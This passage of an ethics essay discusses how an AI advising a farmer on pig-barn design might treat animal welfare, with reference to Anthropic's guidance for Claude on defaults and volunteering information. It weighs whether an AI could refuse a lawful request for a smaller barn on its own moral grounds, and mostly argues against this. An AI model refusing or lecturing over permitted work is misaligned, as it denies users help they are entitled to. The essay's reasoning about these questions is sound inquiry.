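If most farmers used the same AI, its default would work almost like a regulation, though no parliament had voted for it. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to think of its responses as policies, since many people send similar requests. But always designing to the legal minimum is also a policy, and it pushes barns towards that minimum. Showing both designs with their costs is the default that leaves the farmer the most control, and it still takes the pigs into account.

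Anthropic's rules seem to support something between Levels 1 and 2, although they do not mention pig barns. The request is lawful, and refusing it would deny the farmer useful help. Under the rules, the model should volunteer information that a user would want, including the likely change in the law, but should not lecture the farmer on Rachels. The list gives animal welfare no fixed weight, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the model should mention tail docking if the farmer did not ask. The case is easier where docking would be routine, because EU law prohibits that.

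Suppose the farmer reads both plans, understands how the pigs would live in each, and still wants the smaller barn. The AI cannot justify refusing by saying he would want something else on reflection, because he has already reflected as much as anyone can reasonably ask, and the AI has no better way than he does of finding out what he would ideally want. It could appeal to what the public would want, but the evidence on whether people would accept real losses for the sake of pigs is mixed, and most of those who accepted them in Denmark did not own pig farms. A refusal would have to rest on the law or on a direct moral argument about pigs.
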